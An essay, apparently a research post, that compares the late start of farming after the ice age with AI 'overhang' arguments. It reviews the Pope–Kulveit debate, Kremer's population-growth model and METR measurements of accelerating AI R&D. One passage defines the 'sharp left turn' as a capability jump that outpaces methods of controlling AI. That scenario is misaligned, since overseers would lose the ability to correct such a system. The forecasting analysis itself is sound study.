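Something must have made farming more likely everywhere at about the same time. Missing evidence could explain some of the clustering of dates, because root crops leave few remains and rising seas have covered ice-age coasts. But these gaps could hardly hide a long history of cereal growing in western Asia, where archaeologists have searched hardest.

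An external change, most likely the calmer Holocene climate, explains the shared timing of farming better than a genetic or cultural change does. A late genetic change is unlikely because it would have had to reach people on separate continents. A shared stage of culture is more plausible, since ice-age people everywhere inherited stoneworking, fire and a knowledge of plants, and may have improved on them at similar rates. But the ancestors of African and Mexican farmers had been apart for 50,000 years or more, so their traditions should have reached very different stages, and some people should have begun farming at 30 or 20 ka. None is known to have done so for long, and the first lasting farms appeared in western Asia soon after the climate settled.

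After that date, farming began at very different times in different regions. More than 6,000 years separate the first farmers in western Asia from those in sub-Saharan Africa, although the Holocene began for both at once. Local plants and skills must account for much of this difference. Research reported by the University of Plymouth similarly found that people in the eastern Mediterranean were slower to take advantage of the new climate where settlement had been interrupted.

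Neither familiarity with wild cereals nor village life in a good climate was enough by itself to start farming. *New Discovery of Wild Cereal Foraging* (Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology, 2025) describes people harvesting wild cereals far from the Fertile Crescent, the arc of western Asia where wheat and barley farming began. By 11,000 years ago the Jōmon people of Japan lived in settled villages, ate a diet rich in acorns and had more pottery than most early farmers, but they grew few crops until rice arrived from the mainland about 2,500 years ago.

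## Does the delay resemble an overhang in AI?

AI forecasters use the term "overhang" when a resource or ability builds up unused until a missing piece arrives, after which results can jump. The more stable climate of the Holocene looks like such a missing piece, because farming began so soon after it arrived.

The usual example of an overhang is computer hardware, where a longer wait for the software leads to a bigger jump when it arrives. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year, but nobody knows how to write a certain program. Someone who works it out five years from now can run 32 times as many copies on the first day as someone who works it out today.

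For the word to fit prehistory, three things would have to be true:

- people's capacity was in place early and then hardly changed;
- something identifiable was missing and arrived late;
- technology then rose quickly, by more than the earlier trend would have produced.

The genetic evidence doesn't settle whether human cognitive capacity was stable during the delay, since it counts against a single late mutation but not against slow change in many genes. AI researchers argue mostly about the missing piece.

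### What culture released

Some AI safety researchers expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI systems' capabilities that outpaces methods of controlling them. They often cite human evolution as a precedent. Quintin Pope rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023).

Pope argues that in other animals death erases almost everything an individual has learned. Genes carry information to the next generation, but natural selection changes them only slightly each time. A brain changes far more often. If it adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, the total is

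2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion adjustments

Pope calculates that culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as natural selection even if it preserved only one part in 10,000 of this learning. The 100,000 figure is only an illustration, because the one in 10,000 is a guess and nobody knows how an adjustment in a brain compares with a step of evolution.

On this view, humans took off because culture stopped a huge waste, which could happen only once. AI developers have no similar waste to stop. They put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of training millions of small models and deleting them. Pope still thinks AI could advance very fast if it began doing AI research or gathering its own training data, but expects a smaller jump than culture gave humans.

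Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied that animals already had many ways around the loss. Young animals imitate their parents, for example, and beavers inherit dams. In parts of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. These neurons seem to support learning by imitation. If passing on more learning had offered such a large gain, he argued, other animals should have evolved to do it.

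Kulveit suggests that there may have been some other change, such as the arrival of symbolic language. A telephone wire can carry much more than a voice call, and a modem uses the spare capacity without changing the wire. Language may likewise have used spare capacity in channels that apes already had. Such a change could be sudden, and something like it could happen in AI.

Pope answered in the comments that animals were already passing on as much learning as their channels allowed. A young chimpanzee that learns from its mother starts ahead of one that does not, but this head start stays the same from generation to generation, while human culture makes it grow. Kulveit doubted that animals had reached the limit of their channels and thought that something else kept them from passing on more. Pope added that culture's preserving learning that was previously lost need not be the whole explanation,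 only a necessary part of it. Kulveit objected that this made the claim easier to accept but left its implications for AI unclear.

Kulveit's argument about causes is stronger than Pope's. Pope's conclusion depends on knowing how the human takeoff worked, and the experiments on copying and teaching have not settled that. But the same ignorance weakens the case for a sharp left turn, because the human takeoff is a poor basis for predicting another event if nobody can explain it. Kulveit also distrusts strong conclusions drawn from human evolution.

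### The start of culture and the later delay

This exchange is mainly about how cumulative culture began. Paige and Perreault estimate from stone tools that it began about 600,000 years ago, some 300,000 years before the first *Homo sapiens* fossils and almost 590,000 years before farming.

If culture advanced 100,000 times as fast as natural selection, the 300,000 years since Jebel Irhoud would equal 30 billion years of evolution, and the takeoff should have followed soon after culture began. The delay could be explained if people at first preserved far less than one part in 10,000 of what they learned, and that share grew as teaching improved and groups met more often. In that case, the gains from culture came over hundreds of thousands of years rather than in a jump.

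One commenter on Pope's essay raised the related problem that humans seem to have had at least two jumps, behavioral modernity and farming, and an account of how culture began explains at most the first. The African evidence makes even the first jump doubtful, because practices there started and stopped at different times in different regions.

Another commenter argued that Neanderthal tools did not advance in half a million years, while human technology accelerated from the start of our species. This would mean that the missing ability appeared about 300,000 years ago. Paige's scores do not support this argument, because Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* before the Holocene used about the same number of steps to make their stone tools.

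Farming fits the idea of an overhang better, although people did not start farming during the last interglacial, which was also warm. The people who became farmers relied on tools and plant knowledge that earlier generations had built up, so any overhang was in culture as well as in brains. Technological progress after that was fast only compared with what came before. The first factories appeared nearly 11,000 years, or almost 400 generations, after the first farms.

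### Breakthroughs that people overlook

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, looked at how an overhang might form. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, had argued that humans took off abruptly because evolution never selected directly for the ability to build culture. He argued that AI developers, by contrast, always select for usefulness, so they should find improvements as they go and leave no large gap to close.

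Ngo replied that developers can miss things too. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, the field dismissed neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Ngo saw only a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. Computing power keeps growing while they look elsewhere, so a new idea that makes better use of it will produce a larger jump the later somebody finds it. If ideas and computing power can substitute for each other, steady growth in hardware will smooth the jumps out.

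Ngo also considered whether culture becomes useful abruptly. Lewis and Laland's work implies that raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90 to 95 percent roughly doubles how long the skill is likely to last. A commenter pointed out that catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house. Each skill might cross its own threshold suddenly, but the number of skills a group could keep would then rise gradually. That fits the slow increase in the complexity of stone tools.

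Another of Pope's critics suggested that AI faces a "culture overhang" of its own. Early people had to create their culture, but an AI system can read much of what humanity has written. Once it understood science well enough to tell good reasoning from bad, everything it had read might suddenly become more useful.

The evidence so far suggests narrower progress. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. A system that had suddenly become able to use everything in its training data should have improved more widely. This doesn't rule out such a threshold later, although developers who already use one model to filter the next one's training data would get some of the gain before then.

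### Growth that needs no trigger

A stable capacity followed by a late, fast rise does not require a missing piece. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* notes that economists have usually approached the slow progress of prehistory through theories of growth. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offers a simple one with two assumptions:

1. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore improves in proportion to the number of people.
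2. Better technology feeds more people, and the population rises until it reaches the new limit.

Together these make the population's percentage growth rate proportional to its size. If P is the population and a is a constant, then

dP/dt = aP²

P = 1 ÷ (a × years left)

"Years left" means the time until the date at which the formula gives an infinite population. The population doubles each time the years left halve. It doubles about five times between 300,000 and 10,000 years before that date, and the next five doublings take only 9,700 years. The formula produces this speedup without any change in the people or their surroundings.

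In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and, presumably as a joke, gave Friday, November 13, 2026 as the date when the population would become infinite. Population growth had begun to slow by the 1970s. Kremer attributes the slowdown to rising incomes, which eventually lead people to have fewer children.

The curve can still be compared with past populations. The table makes this comparison with the estimates that Kremer used. It keeps von Foerster's date and sets the curve to match the population in 1960.

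| Date | Curve (millions) | Estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 0.7 | 1 |
| 25,000 BC | 7 | 3.3 |
| 5000 BC | 29 | 5 |
| 1000 BC | 67 | 50 |
| AD 1 | 100 | 170 |
| 1700 | 620 | 610 |

A single formula stays within a factor of six of the population estimates across 300,000 years, which is impressive. The largest error is at 5000 BC. Over the next 4,000 years, the estimated population grew tenfold, while the curve predicts slightly more than a doubling. If the estimates are right, something held growth back until the early Holocene and people then caught up, as the climate hypothesis would predict. The record would then show both steady feedback and a modest overhang.

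The estimates are too weak to support much of that. For the 990,000 years before 10,000 BC, Kremer had three figures, all from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. Kremer argues that even large percentage errors hardly matter, because growth in that period was tiny on any estimate. This argument supports the claim that growth was much slower then than now, but not any claim about how population changed within the Pleistocene. Kremer got similar results from other published series, though Equitable Growth warns, in a comparison of long-run estimates, that agreement between estimates does not make them correct.

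Kremer found separate support in places that rising seas had cut off from one another. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, the same order as their land areas. The chance of that order arising at random is 1 in 24. On the even smaller Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. But five cases are too few to separate the effect of population size from the effects of differences in crops, animals and climate. Also, when Kremer set the model to match the Old World, it predicted less than a sixth of the estimated population density in the Americas.

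The simple model leaves out losses of skill like those in southern Africa. Kremer acknowledges in a footnote that small populations might lose technology as fast as they gain it, but considers this of limited importance for the world as a whole. Adding such losses to the model would bring back a population threshold like Henrich's, which could be a missing piece. The model also treats the world as one population, so it can't explain why separate continents took up farming within a few thousand years of one another.

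Even so, the feedback account removes the main reason for calling the whole delay an overhang. In Kremer's model, the delay is long mostly because few people are inventing, not because inventive people lack some final ingredient.

### How fast AI is improving

If feedback produced the human takeoff, forecasters need to know how strong the feedback is in AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Horizons doubled every four months in METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks and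 found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

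AI progress looks slower on work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from test scores with those that OpenAI and Google found on their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A constant doubling time is ordinary exponential growth. Feedback like Kremer's would make each doubling shorter than the last. There are signs of this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR investigation which found that progress there was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's work on research and saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. However, METR's *Independent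 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

### The limits on early people and on AI

Deevey estimated that about a million people were alive 300,000 years ago, and each took many years to grow up. A company can start another copy of a trained model almost at once and run as many as its chips allow. By Kremer's reasoning, this points to a much shorter delay for AI. But copies of one model vary less than people do, and in simulations by Derex and colleagues, a single large group explored few lines of development. An extra copy therefore probably adds less than an extra person would.

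**Copying fidelity.** Early toolmakers could lose a skill when an expert died or an apprentice missed a step. A trained model is a file that a computer can copy exactly. This also favors faster progress, because a group of any size can keep a skill once a model has it. Exact copying does not point to a future jump, since developers have always been able to copy their models and already benefit from this.

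**Stored knowledge.** A Middle Stone Age hunter could learn only from people within reach, while a new model starts with much of the world's written knowledge. It has a harder time keeping what it learns afterward. Kulveit gave the example of explaining something new to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, then opening a new conversation and finding that the model knew nothing about it. Many products now save notes between conversations, though that is different from learning a skill.

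The loss of what AI copies learn at work is the closest parallel in AI to the loss at death in Pope's account. If developers found a way for millions of copies to keep and combine what they learn, the gain could be large and sudden. Of all the differences, this one most supports an overhang in AI, though nobody knows how much useful learning is now being lost.

**Experiments.** A forager who tried a new crop had to wait a season for the result and might go hungry if it failed. An AI system can write and test a short program in seconds. This speed advantage shrinks where results are slow or hard to judge. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

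Large AI experiments need computing power as well as ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this model:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Ten times as much labor, counting work by AI, would speed up progress only about 3.5 times if computing power stayed the same. Tadepalli reasons that Anthropic would have bought more computing power as AI made its researchers more productive, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to less than half.

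Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets the same acceleration differently, arguing that a shortage of computing power cannot yet be a strict limit because progress doubled without faster growth in computing power. Davidson considers it plausible, though, that such a limit will appear later. If Tadepalli is right about the extra computing power for research, Davidson's evidence against a limit is weaker. Either way, experiments point to fast progress in software and slower progress wherever testing an idea takes a large training run or months in the real world.

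**Materials.** Foragers depended on wild food and could not change the ice-age climate. AI depends on chips, electricity and data centers, which take time to build even with better software. Companies can build more of them, so this limit is less strict than the climate was, but it should slow any feedback loop that depends on hardware.

The same hardware also makes a jump possible, because a company that discovers a better way to run its models can use it on every suitable chip it already owns. Someone who invented a better arrow 70,000 years ago had to teach neighbors to make it one at a time, and each of them had to find stone for it.
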